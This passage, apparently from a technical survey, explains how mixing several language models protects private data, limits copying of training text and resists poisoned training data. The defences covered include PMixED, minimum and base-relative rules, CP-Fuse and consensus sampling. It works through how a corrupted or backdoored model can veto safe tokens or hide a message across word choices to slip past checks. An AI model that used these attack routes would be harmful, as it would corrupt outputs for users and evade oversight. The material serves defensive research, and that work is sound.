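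They also tried to extract secrets from models fine-tuned on sentences containing random numbers of two to five digits, using the prompt "My number is:". At least 90% of the numbers an unprotected model produced were real secrets. SubMix stopped the attack even with ε at 100, where the formal guarantee is nearly worthless. This suggests that the mixing gives more protection than the proof guarantees, at least against this simple attack.

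PMixED used 80 models and selected each with a probability of 3%. It did slightly better than DP-SGD on WikiText-103 and about 3 points better on One Billion Word, a collection of separate sentences. The comparison understates PMixED's protection, because PMixED's guarantee covers the removal of an entire shard, whereas the DP-SGD guarantee covered one example. However, PMixED's limit of 1,024 tokens is only a page or two of text, while a model trained with DP-SGD can generate any amount.

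The same group addressed this limit in *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram, 2024). Their new version, AdaPMixED, calculates privacy loss from how much each prediction actually depended on each shard, instead of assuming the worst case for every token. When the models agree, the loss is tiny. A noisy test also detects tokens on which the private and public models differ greatly and leaves those to the public model. Over 9,728 predictions on WikiText-103, AdaPMixED reduced ε from PMixED's 4.4 to 0.92 and perplexity from 38.07 to 31.75. Most of the improvement came from calculating the privacy loss more exactly.

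AdaPMixED predicted 99,840 tokens with an ε of 5.248 and a perplexity about 2.5 points lower than DP-SGD at ε = 8. The original PMixED was indistinguishable from the public model over that many tokens. But AdaPMixED's ε depends on the private data, so publishing it or checking it against a preset limit can leak information. The operator also learns the privacy loss only after the predictions are made.

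### Averaging scores from many prompts

Amin and colleagues' method aims to produce synthetic text, such as invented medical notes that researchers can share in place of real ones. It splits the sensitive data among prompts to a single model rather than training separate models. Each prompt contains one sensitive text and asks for a similar one.

Before a language model calculates probabilities, it gives every token a numerical score, or logit. Amin and colleagues run a batch of prompts in parallel, shift each prompt's scores so that the highest equals a constant c, and raise any score below −c to −c. They then average the scores across the batch, divide by a temperature τ (higher values make the choice more random), convert the result to probabilities and draw one token. They append that token to every prompt in the batch and repeat.

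Drawing a token this way is an example of the exponential mechanism, a standard technique in differential privacy, so it needs no extra noise. With a batch of 250 prompts and c = 10, adding or removing a prompt moves each average score by at most 10/250 = 0.04. At τ = 2, this changes any token's probability by a factor of at most e<sup>0.04</sup>, or about 4%.

Many tokens are predictable without any sensitive text, especially in rigid formats, so the system also runs a public prompt with nothing sensitive in it. If a noisy comparison shows that the public prompt's prediction is close to the batch's, the system takes the token from the public prompt. The privacy loss grows only with the number of tokens drawn from the sensitive batch, each of which also adds the loss from a comparison. In highly structured data, as few as 20% of all tokens can come from the sensitive batch.

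Amin and colleagues tested this on film records in JSON, a format in which one misplaced bracket can make a record unreadable. At ε = 1 and τ = 2.5, using public tokens raised the share of readable records from 4.9% to 79.3%, and the number of records generated within the same privacy budget from 138 to 1,178.

Earlier methods of this kind had produced fewer than ten synthetic texts at reasonable privacy levels. Amin and colleagues used Gemma 1.1, a model with two billion parameters, to produce between 2,500 and 200,000 for training text classifiers. In another test, they put examples into a language model's prompt to show it how to classify news stories. The model was right 78.7% of the time with 64 synthetic examples at ε = 1, compared with 84.7% with 64 real examples and 75.3% with four real examples. The synthetic text was still less useful than the best text from privately fine-tuned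 models.

### What came next

Averaging predictions from prompts about unrelated subjects produces text that resembles none of them. In *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference*, Amin, Avestimehr and colleagues (2025) measured how closely synthetic restaurant and business reviews resembled real ones, on a scale where real reviews scored 0.87. Even without privacy protection, the 2024 method scored 0.13. A different version of the model and more examples per prompt raised this to 0.46, and grouping similar reviews into the same batch raised it to 0.65. They keep the grouping private by finding the groups' centres in public data.

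They also replace the average score with the median. When most prompts in a batch give a token the same score, removing one prompt doesn't change the median, although it could shift the average. This reduces the privacy loss for batches whose prompts give similar scores. Like AdaPMixED's guarantee, the resulting guarantee depends on the actual data, but it also depends on the text produced.

*InvisibleInk* (2025) goes further in using public predictions. It limits only the difference between the private and public scores, because much of a score reflects ordinary grammar and general knowledge that a public prompt would also supply. It also draws from a short list of candidates based on the public scores, which excludes the many implausible tokens without revealing anything private. Each generated token still uses some of the privacy budget. *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework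 for Large Language Models* (2025) blends public and private tokens in a similar way, but reports a remaining gap in quality compared with private fine-tuning.

*Optimal Domain-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) points out that, in PMixED, a public distribution with many near-zero probabilities can force the mixture very close to it. In the earlier example, if the public model gives "lithium" a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.10, and the difference goes to "ibuprofen", the shard model's weight falls from 25% to about 2%. The private data therefore have the least influence where they contain information that the public model lacks.

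In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) trained 128 models on overlapping subsets of the private data, with each record in exactly half of the subsets. The system secretly chooses one of these models. At every token, all the models vote among candidates that the public model proposes, and the system adds noise to the chosen model's vote in proportion to how much the models disagree. When the models all agree, it adds no noise, because the answer would be the same whichever model it had chosen. This happened at about 83% of positions in WikiText-103.

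They compared their method with their own version of PMixED, again using GPT-2. They set both methods so that an attacker guessing whether a given record was in the training data could provably be right no more than about 73% of the time. The table shows how much of the accuracy gained from unprotected private models remained after adding protection.

| Tokens answered | Gain kept by the 2026 method | Gain kept by PMixED | PMixED tokens that came from the public model alone |
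|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98.4% | 55.7% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 98.0% | 37.0% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 98.1% | 19.3% | 53% |
| 100,000 | 98.0% | 7.6% | 72% |
| 1,000,000 | 98.0% | 3.0% | 85% |

The PMixED figures use the more generous of two ways to calculate its privacy budget, and they agree with Flemings and colleagues' finding that PMixED loses its value over long runs. The comparison may be unfair to PMixED, because it used only 2,048 articles and at most 32 shards, and having more shards allows a weaker pull toward the public model's predictions. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani also did not test AdaPMixED. Their own method gives a weaker kind of guarantee than differential privacy, which holds for every possible dataset, because it limits what an attacker can learn only when the training set is chosen at random.

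SubMix and PMixED are therefore mainly of historical interest as ways to keep data private. In this line of research, prompting one model has largely replaced them for generating synthetic text, and better accounting methods now exist for models trained on separate data. SubMix and PMixED are still useful for understanding poisoning because, unlike the 2026 method, they confine each example to a single part of the system.

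### What this means for a poisoned shard

Differential privacy also limits poisoning, because its definition applies to an attacker's document just as it does to a patient's record.

With PMixED's ε of 8, one shard can multiply the probability of any output by at most e<sup>8</sup>, or about 3,000, plus the small allowance δ. If models trained on clean data would produce a particular harmful text once in a million runs, poisoning one shard can raise this to about 0.3%. The limit guarantees nothing for a text they would produce once in a thousand runs, because it is then above 100%. For two poisoned shards, the factor is roughly squared, to about nine million. Flemings and colleagues prove the limit for removing a shard. When all the models take part, the same calculation also covers a shard that an attacker rewrites, because PMixED pulls the corrupted model towards the public one as it does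 every other model.

Such a guarantee limits how much poisoned data can shift the probabilities of the next token, but it does not guarantee which token is chosen. Two runs on the same prompt can produce different tokens even when the training data is not poisoned, so there is no single clean answer to certify.

A plain average without a public model has a simpler limit. The probability of a token t is

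p(t) = (p<sub>1</sub>(t) + p<sub>2</sub>(t) + … + p<sub>m</sub>(t)) / m.

If an attacker controls one of the m models and makes it put all its probability on t, then p(t) is at least 1/m, whatever the other models predict. With 20 models, the attacker's token has at least a 5% chance at every step of the response, even if the other 19 models agree on a different token. In a vote, those 19 models would rule it out. Averaging still limits the damage, because one corrupted model cannot change the probability of any token or set of tokens by more than 1/m.

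The pull towards a public model greatly reduces this share. Suppose the public model and 19 clean models each give a harmful token a probability of 0.001, and one corrupted model gives it 1. Without the pull, the average over the 20 clean and corrupted models is 5.1%. With the bound of 0.223 from the earlier example, the pull lowers the corrupted model's probability to 1.7%, and the average falls to 0.18%. PMixED averages only the models randomly selected for each token, so a corrupted model can have a larger share of the average for a single token. With 80 models and a selection probability of 3%, usually two or three models are selected, and sometimes just one. Over many tokens, a corrupted model's share before the pull still averages slightly less than 1/80.

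Averaging scores instead of probabilities also helps, because one source can then change a token's probability by at most a fixed factor. Amin and colleagues applied this to prompts, but the arithmetic would be the same for shard models. With 20 models, scores limited to between −10 and 10, and a temperature of 1, replacing one model could multiply a token's probability by at most e², or about 7.4. A token with a probability of 0.1% would rise to at most 0.74%, compared with about 5% if probabilities were averaged.

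These protections depend on a public model that the attacker has not reached. In privacy research, "public" means only that the training data contains no secrets. If the public model has learned a backdoor, PMixED pulls every shard model's predictions towards the public model's. An attacker can also disable SubMix's private models. A corrupted part that makes strange predictions can use up its budget quickly, and when one part runs out, the whole system permanently falls back on the public model.

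A method can also protect privacy without protecting against harmful text. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani planted a string in the private data and forced every model whose training set contained it to reproduce it perfectly. With enough noise, the string appeared about half the time whether or not the secretly chosen model had seen it, so its appearance no longer revealed that model's training data. But an attacker who only wanted the string to appear would still succeed about half the time. Since each record goes into the training sets of half of the 128 models, a single planted record can reach 64 of them.

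Splitting the data into separate shards prevents one record from spreading like that, but averaging still passes on part of whatever the corrupted model predicts. The average gives the attacker's token a lower probability than the corrupted model does, but the other models can't block it.

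## Keeping only the probability that the models share

A stricter way to combine the models is to keep only the probability they share, which for each token is the lowest probability any of them gives it. If one model gives a token 0.9 and another gives it 0.01, the token scores 0.01, so a single confident model is much less likely to put the token in the output. The idea comes from research on copyright, where the worry is that a model will reproduce a book or a program from its training data.

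### Near access-freeness and the minimum rule

To prove infringement in the United States, a copyright holder must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to it. A model trained without the work never had access, so any resemblance in its output is a coincidence. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned this into a mathematical standard called near access-freeness. Let safe<sub>C</sub> be a model trained without the work C. A model p is near access-free on a prompt x, with a limit of b bits, if for every protected work C and every output y

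p(y | x) ≤ 2<sup>b</sup> · safe<sub>C</sub>(y | x).

The same limit applies to any set of outputs, such as all texts that closely resemble C, because it holds for each output and their probabilities add up. If the safe model would produce such a text by chance once in a billion runs, a model with a limit of one bit would produce one at most twice in a billion runs.

Training a separate safe model for every protected work would be impractical. Vyas and colleagues instead split the data into two parts, with each work in only one of them, and train models q<sub>1</sub> and q<sub>2</sub> on the parts. Whichever work is at issue, one of the two models has never seen it. The minimum rule then gives each output the smaller of its two probabilities and rescales:

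p(y | x) = min(q<sub>1</sub>(y | x), q<sub>2</sub>(y | x)) / Z(x).

Z is the overlap, the sum of all these minimums before rescaling. It equals one minus the total variation distance between the models, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The minimum never exceeds either model's probability, so p(y | x) is at most q<sub>1</sub>(y | x)/Z and at most q<sub>2</sub>(y | x)/Z. The limit is therefore log<sub>2</sub>(1/Z) bits. An overlap of 0.5 lets the probability of copying at most double, while an overlap of 0.01 lets it grow up to a hundredfold.

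In Vyas and colleagues' example, each model outputs a different memorised text half the time and otherwise draws from a distribution q that both models have learned. Each memorised text has a probability of 0.5 under one model and zero under the other, so the minimum is zero. Every other text keeps half its probability under q. The overlap is therefore 0.5, and rescaling gives exactly q, so the combined model never outputs either memorised text.

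If a work can appear in up to m training examples, splitting the data into m + 1 parts leaves at least one model that has not seen it, and the rule takes the minimum probability over all the models. Likewise, if an attacker poisons the data by adding or removing k examples, at least one of k + 1 models is clean, and the combination gives any harmful token at most the clean model's probability divided by Z. Unlike a vote, which needs a clean majority, this limit holds with only one clean model, and it doesn't need the random noise that privacy methods often add.

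Vyas and colleagues tested the rule one token at a time, on pairs of language models trained on separate parts of a collection of web text. It slightly improved prediction. The average loss, a measure of error, fell from 3.2 to 3.16 for models with 350 million parameters and from 3.87 to 3.78 for models with 125 million. If the logarithms are natural, as the size of the losses suggests, the average values of log(1/Z) correspond to a typical overlap of about 80% for the larger models and 60% for the smaller ones. However, the test used ordinary models and text, and nobody was trying to make the models disagree.

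### When the overlap is small

A small overlap makes the guarantee worthless. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proved that the minimum rule can then reproduce training text word for word. His construction uses models that keep a lookup table of their training texts, indexed by the ideas in them. Given a prompt that describes a stored text, such a model prints the text with certainty. Cohen's illustration is a request for rhyming advice about going through life, which brings back *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*

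Suppose the first model's table contains the book, and the second model, which has never seen it, would write it by chance with probability 10<sup>−30</sup>. The minimum of the two models' probabilities is 10<sup>−30</sup> for the book and zero for everything else, because the first model gives no probability to any other response. Rescaling the minimum to sum to 1 gives the book a probability of 1. This is consistent with the theorem, because the overlap is also 10<sup>−30</sup>, which makes the limit on the book's probability 1.

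Real models don't behave like lookup tables on most prompts, but when a prompt triggers a memorised passage, one model is nearly certain of the next token and the other is not. The overlap is therefore likely to be small when copying is a concern. Cohen also shows that a fixed limit for each prompt does not protect against someone who sends many prompts, because each answer can leak a little more of the data.

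Limits on single tokens also add up over a long response. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) sets a budget for how far a strong model that may have memorised protected text can diverge from a safe model over the whole response. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026) reports that, at that system's published setting, this budget gave no guarantee for any of the protected passages tested.

### CP-Fuse

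Combining models token by token also doesn't track which model has been supplying the text so far. Suppose one model has memorised a passage and gives the passage's next token a probability of 0.99 and an alternative 0.01, while a model that has never seen the passage gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The minimums are 0.2 and 0.01, so the memorised token has a probability of 0.95 after rescaling. With the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two probabilities, it has 0.83 after rescaling. In both cases, the more confident model largely determines which token is chosen, and it can do so again at the next token.

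Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, addressed this with CP-Fuse, which keeps a running account of each model's contribution. At each token, it chooses the distribution p that makes the larger of these two quantities, for i = 1 and 2, as small as possible:

KL(p ‖ p<sub>i</sub>) + log( p(text so far) / p<sub>i</sub>(text so far) ).

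KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/p<sub>i</sub>) over tokens drawn from p. The second term is large for a model that gave the text so far a low probability, so the rule chooses a p closer to that model's distribution. The solution raises each model's probabilities to a power and multiplies the results, and CP-Fuse finds the two powers by grid search. If the first model has given the text so far a higher probability than the second, either the next token makes their total log-probabilities equal on average, or CP-Fuse uses the second model alone. A memorised passage therefore becomes harder to continue as it gets longer.

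To test this, Abad and colleagues overtrained models with seven billion parameters on 3,000 examples each, for 50 passes through the data, until they reproduced their training text. The table gives the average length, in characters, of exact copies among the worst 5% of outputs. Each range covers the results for the two halves of the data.

| Type of text | Overtrained model | Geometric mean at each token | CP-Fuse |
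|---|---|---|---|
| Python programs | 1,394–1,470 | 273–285 | 68–70 |
| Abstracts of mathematics papers | 1,398–1,571 | 163–342 | 49–56 |
| Short stories | 1,142–1,316 | 31–37 | 26–28 |

Abad and colleagues describe the reduction as more than 25-fold, which holds for the abstracts and stories, but for the programs it was about 21-fold. Models that had never seen the texts still matched 23 to 45 characters of them, so some matching is unavoidable. The programs passed about as many tests as those from the overtrained models, and an automated judge rated the stories as equally fluent.

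Abad and colleagues compared against the geometric mean version and did not test the minimum rule itself. Their method assumes that no protected text appears in both halves of the data.

### Why averaging keeps part of a one-source change

Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, use agreement rules to defend against poisoned fine-tuning data. They consider a developer who buys data for one task from several suppliers and fine-tunes a copy of the same base model on each supplier's data. All the datasets should teach the useful skill, while accidents and sabotage should differ between suppliers. Narang and colleagues assume that more of the datasets teach the skill than share any one unwanted behaviour.

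One common safeguard is to train a single model while penalising its KL divergence from each of the separately trained models. Narang and colleagues prove that, with two models, this penalty alone produces the rescaled geometric mean if the divergence is measured in one direction and the arithmetic mean if it is measured in the other. Both means keep part of a change that came from only one source.

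Let π<sub>0</sub>(v) be the base model's probability for a token v. Suppose the first model raises it to (1 + δ) · π<sub>0</sub>(v) and the second leaves it alone. The arithmetic mean gives

(1 + δ/2) · π<sub>0</sub>(v),

which keeps half the increase. The geometric mean gives at least √(1 + δ) · π<sub>0</sub>(v), and rescaling can push it higher, because the square roots of the products never add up to more than one. If the base probability is 0.01 and one source raises it to 0.04, the arithmetic mean is 0.025 and the geometric mean is at least 0.02. The minimum, before rescaling, is still 0.01.

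### Minimum, base-relative and quorum rules

Narang and colleagues use three rules for each token. The first is the minimum rule, applied to however many models there are.

For each token, the base-relative rule compares how much each model has changed the probability from the base model's, instead of comparing the probabilities themselves. If every model has raised the probability, the rule adds the smallest increase to the base probability. If every model has lowered it, the rule subtracts the smallest decrease. If some models have raised it and others have lowered it, or any model has left it unchanged, the token keeps its base probability. The rule then rescales the resulting values so that they add up to one.

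Narang and colleagues give two examples with a vocabulary of three tokens and the same base model.

| | Token a | Token b | Token c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| **Example 1:** first model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Second model | 0.38 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Minimum rule | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Base-relative rule | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| **Example 2:** first model | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Second model | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
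| Minimum rule | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Base-relative rule | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

In the first example, both models raise the probability of token a and disagree about the others. If a represents the useful skill, the minimum rule does better because it gives that token a probability of 1, while the base-relative rule gives it less. In the second example, the models disagree about every token. The base-relative rule returns the base model's distribution, whereas under the minimum rule token b, which only the first model favoured, ties with a as the most likely token.

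The quorum rule doesn't require all the models to agree. It scores a token by the q-th largest probability that any model gives it, so fewer than q models cannot raise the score by themselves. When q equals the number of models, this is the minimum rule. A developer has to guess how many sources share any one harmful behaviour and how many teach the skill, because q should be higher than the first number but no higher than the second.

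Narang and colleagues also devised a way to match continuations that have the same meaning but different wording, and they trained one new model on the text that the combined models produced.

### Three experiments and a quorum test

In the first experiment, Narang and colleagues made two datasets of 1,000 examples. Training on either one taught Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters, to end each answer with a line starting "Joke:". It also learned to open with "Eagle:" from one dataset and "Topaz:" from the other. Under the minimum rule, 305 of 320 responses ended with the joke line, and none opened with either prefix. A rule that required agreement on whole responses returned nothing.

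The second experiment used subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that never mentions it. Narang and colleagues instructed the base model to prefer pandas, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed any output that named the animal. They did the same with eagles. They then fine-tuned one model on each set of numbers, plus examples that taught the joke ending. The base-relative rule kept the joke ending in 88.3% of responses. When asked for a favourite animal, the combined models named pandas 4.3% of the time, compared with 4.6% for the base model. For eagles, the figures were 21.4% and 19.8%.

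They got a similar result without fine-tuning, by adding a mild animal preference to a commercial model's instructions. With GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, each instructed copy named its animal 64 to 75 percentage points more often than the base did, and the base-relative combination reduced this excess to 2.3 points. With Kimi K2.6, a newer model, the excess was 34 to 41 points for the instructed copies and 1.5 points for the combination.

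The third experiment tested a more serious harm, bad medical advice. Narang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to identify what a user was asking for, and mixed either good or bad medical advice into each copy's training data. They combined four models at a time and varied how many were trained on bad advice. Another language model judged 80 medical answers from each combination, five for each of 16 prompts. On their own, the three models trained on bad advice gave harmful advice in 39, 46 and 44 of 80 answers, and the base model did so once. The table shows the number of harmful answers out of 80.

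| Method | One bad model in four | Two bad models | Three bad models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quorum of three | 1 | 13 | 36 |
| Minimum rule | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| Base-relative rule | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Averaging the models' fine-tuned parameters | 5 | 19 | 29 |
| Training one model on all the data | 17 | 19 | 34 |

Every method in the table correctly identified the purpose of 85% to 88% of requests, compared with 66% for the base model, so the differences in harm did not arise because some methods were worse at this task. The base-relative rule produced three or four harmful answers, even when three of the four models were bad. A separate test with five bad models out of six gave a similar ranking. Out of 320 answers, 5 were harmful under the base-relative rule, 22 under the minimum rule and 28 after training on all the data.

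The sample is small, and the bad models were hardly independent, since they were trained on the same bad dataset and differed only in random seed. The setting also favours the base-relative rule, because the base model gave almost no harmful advice, so returning to it was safe.

The quorum rule did better than the minimum rule when one source failed to teach the skill. Narang and colleagues took four datasets, each with its own prefix, and deleted the jokes from one. The minimum rule then produced no joke endings in 128 responses, since a single model could block them, while a quorum of three produced 104. Neither rule began any response with a prefix. But in the medical results, once three models shared a harmful behaviour, a quorum of three produced it almost as often as a bad model on its own.

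### A hostile model can veto the safe token

The minimum rule lets any model block a token, so a clean model can block harmful tokens, but a corrupted model can also block safe ones. Suppose a clean model gives a safe token a probability of 0.98 and a harmful token 0.02, while a corrupted model gives them 0 and 1. The minimums are 0 and 0.02, so after rescaling, the harmful token has a probability of 1. A plain average would have given it 0.51.

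The guarantee holds, but it doesn't constrain the harmful token. The overlap is 0.02, so the limit on that token's probability is the clean model's 0.02 divided by 0.02, which is 1. This is Cohen's construction with an attacker in place of the lookup table. Adding more clean models doesn't help, because one model that gives the safe token zero probability is enough to remove it. The table shows the harmful token's probability under each rule, assuming the base model gives it 0.03.

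| Rule | One clean model and one corrupted | Nineteen clean models and one corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 51% | 6.9% |
| Minimum | 100% | 100% |
| Base-relative | 3% | 3% |
| Majority vote | tie | 0% |

Even if the corrupted model gives the safe token a probability of 0.0001 rather than zero, the harmful token still ends up with 99.5%. If these are the only two tokens, the harmful one ends up more likely whenever the clean model gives it more probability than the corrupted model gives the safe one. This probably explains why the prefix experiment went well even though each model had learned to open with its own prefix. A model that has never learned to open with "Eagle:" gives that word a tiny probability, so an ordinary opening could still be chosen even if the models gave it very little probability. An attacker would do better with a harmful token that is already plausible under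 clean models, such as "Sure" in place of "Sorry".

CP-Fuse has the same weakness at the first token. If the corrupted model gives the safe token zero probability, any mixture that includes the safe token is infinitely far from that model, so the best remaining choice is the harmful token.

The medical results are consistent with a milder form of this veto. With one bad model in four, the minimum rule gave eight harmful answers and the quorum of three gave one. One bad model can keep a safe token's probability low under the minimum rule, but a quorum of three requires two models to do so. With two bad models, the quorum therefore loses its advantage, and both rules gave 13 harmful answers. There were so few prompts that the pattern could be partly due to chance.

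The base-relative rule resists the veto because disagreement returns a token to its base probability instead of to zero. In the example, the clean model lowers the harmful token's probability from 0.03 to 0.02 and the corrupted model raises it to 1. They disagree about both tokens, so the rule returns the base distribution. In general, each token's score before rescaling lies between the base model's probability and any clean model's. The harmful token's final probability is therefore at most the larger of those two probabilities, divided by the overlap between the base model and the clean model, which the attacker cannot influence.

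An attacker can still cancel the fine-tuning. If one source moves every token's probability in the opposite direction from the others, the rule falls back to the base model, which in the medical experiment would have meant recognising 66% of requests instead of 87%. If the base model contains a backdoor, disagreement between the sources restores it. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested sources that tailor their data to a known rule. The calculations here therefore show what such a source could do if its training succeeded completely, and nobody has measured how close a real one would get.

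Using the median of the models' probabilities avoids the veto without relying on a base model, provided that most of the models are clean. The median for each output then lies between the lowest and highest clean probabilities, whatever the corrupted models do. The median rule is close to a quorum of half the models. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, proved that it gives any set of harmful outputs at most the sum of the clean models' probabilities for that set, divided by the overlap among the clean models. If 11 of 20 models are clean, each clean model gives harmful tokens a total probability of 0.001, and their overlap is 0.5, the limit is 0.022. The defender can't calculate this limit from the predictions, though, without knowing which models are clean.

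Another remedy is to stop rescaling and give no answer when the overlap is small. Kalai and colleagues do this for whole responses. A hostile model can then force the system to abstain, but not to give a harmful answer.

### Counting corrupted sources instead of examples

Narang and colleagues argue that certificates based on voting address the wrong threat. Those certificates count poisoned examples, but a dishonest supplier can corrupt every example it delivers. If a supplier provides 5,000 of 100,000 examples and a hash spreads the examples over 20 shards, each shard receives about 250 from that supplier. Even a vote of 20 to 0 certifies nothing against that supplier, because its data reach every model.

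The objection applies to how the data are divided, and a defender can avoid it by giving each supplier its own shard. Levine and Feizi's proof already assumes that an attacker fully controls any shard with one bad example. The vote margin that certifies a token against k poisoned examples therefore certifies it against k corrupted suppliers, whatever they put in their data. The certificate also covers k poisoned examples scattered among honest suppliers. Rewriting an example counts as one change instead of two, because the new version stays in the same shard.

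This works only if the defender knows where each example came from, which Narang and colleagues also assume. A company that sells data under five names controls five votes, and it can also fake the agreement that a quorum relies on. Two honest suppliers may have copied the same poisoned web page, and then one attack corrupts both their datasets.

The number of suppliers also limits what a vote can certify. Protection against a single dishonest supplier requires at least three suppliers whose models all agree, so the two-source experiments could not have provided it. With three bad models out of four, a vote would produce the bad models' choice whenever they agreed. The base-relative rule kept harmful advice rare in that case because one good model was enough to block a change. If the base model is sound, the rule gives a developer with only a few suppliers some protection that a vote can't.

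## Requiring agreement on the whole response

Some harms are spread across so many tokens that they can't be detected in any single one. Suppose a hostile model hides a message in ordinary prose by choosing between two equally natural words at 60 points. A clean model gives each of those words a probability of 0.5, so none of them looks odd. But if the two models agree everywhere else, the hostile model gives the finished text 2<sup>60</sup> (about 10<sup>18</sup>) times the probability that the clean model does. The minimum rule, applied token by token, would pass the message on intact, because at each of the 60 points the hostile model gives the other word zero probability, and rescaling then raises the chosen word's probability to 1.

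Kalai and colleagues compare the probabilities that different models assign to a complete response, rather than relying on inspection of the text. They cite results showing that even a highly capable inspector cannot reliably detect some hidden messages and some deliberate weaknesses in computer programs. If two models independently wrote exactly the same response, it would be reasonable to return it even if one of them were hostile, because the other had written it too. Long responses almost never match exactly, so Kalai and colleagues look for similar probabilities instead. This can discard an excellent response that only one model can write. They accept this loss because a model that stands out from the others may also be the malicious one.

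### Consensus sampling

Let m be the number of models and s the number that the defender assumes are safe, without knowing which ones. Consensus sampling then works as follows:

1. Pick one of the m models at random and have it write a complete response.
2. Calculate the probability that each model gives this response, by multiplying its probabilities for the successive tokens.
3. Accept the response with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all m.
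4. After a rejection, go back to the first step. After R rejections, abstain.

With three models and s = 2, the system accepts a draft with probability 4.5/5, or 90%, if the models' probabilities for it are in the proportion 4 to 5 to 6. If one model gives a draft a probability of 1 and the other two give it 10<sup>−30</sup>, the system accepts it with probability of about 3 × 10<sup>−30</sup>. When s equals m, the system accepts every draft, which is the same as picking a model at random. When s is 1, the system applies the minimum rule to whole responses, but abstains instead of rescaling.

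Kalai and colleagues prove a limit on harm. Let U be any set of unsafe responses, and call a model's total probability for that set its risk. If S is a set of s safe models, the chance that the system returns something in U is at most

R · (1/s) · Σ<sub>i∈S</sub> p<sub>i</sub>(U),

which is R times the average risk of the safe models. The proof is short. In any one round, the chance of drawing a response y is the average of all m probabilities for y. Multiplying by the chance of acceptance cancels that average and leaves the average of the s smallest probabilities. This can't be larger than the average over the safe models, because no choice of s models has a lower average than the s smallest. Adding up over all the responses in U, one round returns an unsafe response with at most the safe models' average risk, and there are at most R rounds.

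The limit holds for every set U, so a defender doesn't have to list the harmful texts in advance, as they must for validity. It also doesn't require a clean majority. Kalai and colleagues show that the system behaves exactly as if the safe models had written R drafts and an attacker could either choose one of them or make the system abstain. The attacker therefore has R + 1 options and can leak up to log<sub>2</sub>(R + 1) bits of information, which is two bits when R = 3.

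### What abstaining does to the veto

Under the minimum rule, a corrupted model could make a harmful token certain by giving the safe one zero probability. Suppose the two tokens are complete responses and s is 1. The clean model gives the safe response a probability of 0.98 and the harmful one 0.02, and the corrupted model gives them 0 and 1.

The system never accepts the safe response, because one model gives it probability zero. It draws the harmful response with probability (0.02 + 1)/2 = 0.51 and accepts it with probability 0.02/0.51. One round therefore returns the harmful response 2% of the time and no response the other 98%.

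| Rounds allowed (R) | Harmful response | Safe response | Abstention | Limit on harm from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 0% | 82% | 20% |
| 50 | 64% | 0% | 36% | 100% |

Every response the system does return is harmful. In general, R changes how often the system answers but not the distribution of its answers. With s = 1, that distribution is the minimum rule's after rescaling. All the extra protection comes from abstaining, so a user who resubmits the prompt until the system answers will undo it.

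Adding a second clean model greatly improves the outcome, provided that the defender also raises s to 2. The corrupted model can then push only one of the two smallest probabilities for the safe response to zero. If s stayed at 1, the corrupted model could still block the safe response by itself. With s at 2, a single round returns the safe response 49% of the time and the harmful one 2% of the time. With ten rounds, the system answers 99.9% of the time, and about 4% of its answers are harmful.

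More generally, when the safe models are a majority and s is set to their number, the chance of abstaining is at most

(1 − Δ/s)<sup>R</sup>,

where Δ is the overlap among the safe models. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, this is 0.9<sup>R</sup>, or about 12% after 20 rounds. Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other way of combining the models can abstain less often without weakening the worst-case limit on harm.

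### Backdoors, shards and repeated prompts

Kalai and colleagues argue that an attacker must plant the same backdoor in more than m − s of the models for it to get through. If s models still respond safely to the trigger, the limit applies to that prompt as to any other. The researchers expect less benefit against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, because one jailbreak often works on many models from different developers.

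The argument allows models from any source, so it applies directly to models trained on separate shards. With 20 shards, an attacker who adds k examples leaves at least 20 − k clean models, so the defender can set s to 20 − k. The abstention theorem requires a clean majority, so k can be at most 9, the same maximum as for a unanimous vote. With s = 1, the limit on harm holds with up to 19 poisoned shards, but a single poisoned shard can stop the system from giving any safe answer.

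The limit on harm applies to each prompt separately. If the safe models would produce a harmful response once in a million attempts and R is 10, the limit for one prompt is 1 in 100,000. Over 100,000 prompts, the limit on the chance of at least one harmful response reaches 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

The more serious difficulty is too little overlap between the models. Kalai and colleagues warn that even benign language models may put very little probability on the same long responses, and note that Vyas and colleagues found this with models trained in the same way. They expect more overlap on yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified answers such as chemical formulas. For longer texts, one of their suggestions is to have large models write short hints for a small, less capable model that then writes every draft. Another is to multiply the chance of acceptance by 2<sup>L</sup>,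 up to a maximum of 1, which also multiplies the limit on harm by 2<sup>L</sup>. With L = 10, the limit is about a thousand times higher.

### Measured abstention

Kalai and colleagues tested the method on images, using Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates a picture as a sequence of tokens. Two of their three sources were the ordinary model, and the third hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in each picture. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. But the two safe sources agreed perfectly because they were the same model, so the test doesn't show how often separately trained models would agree.

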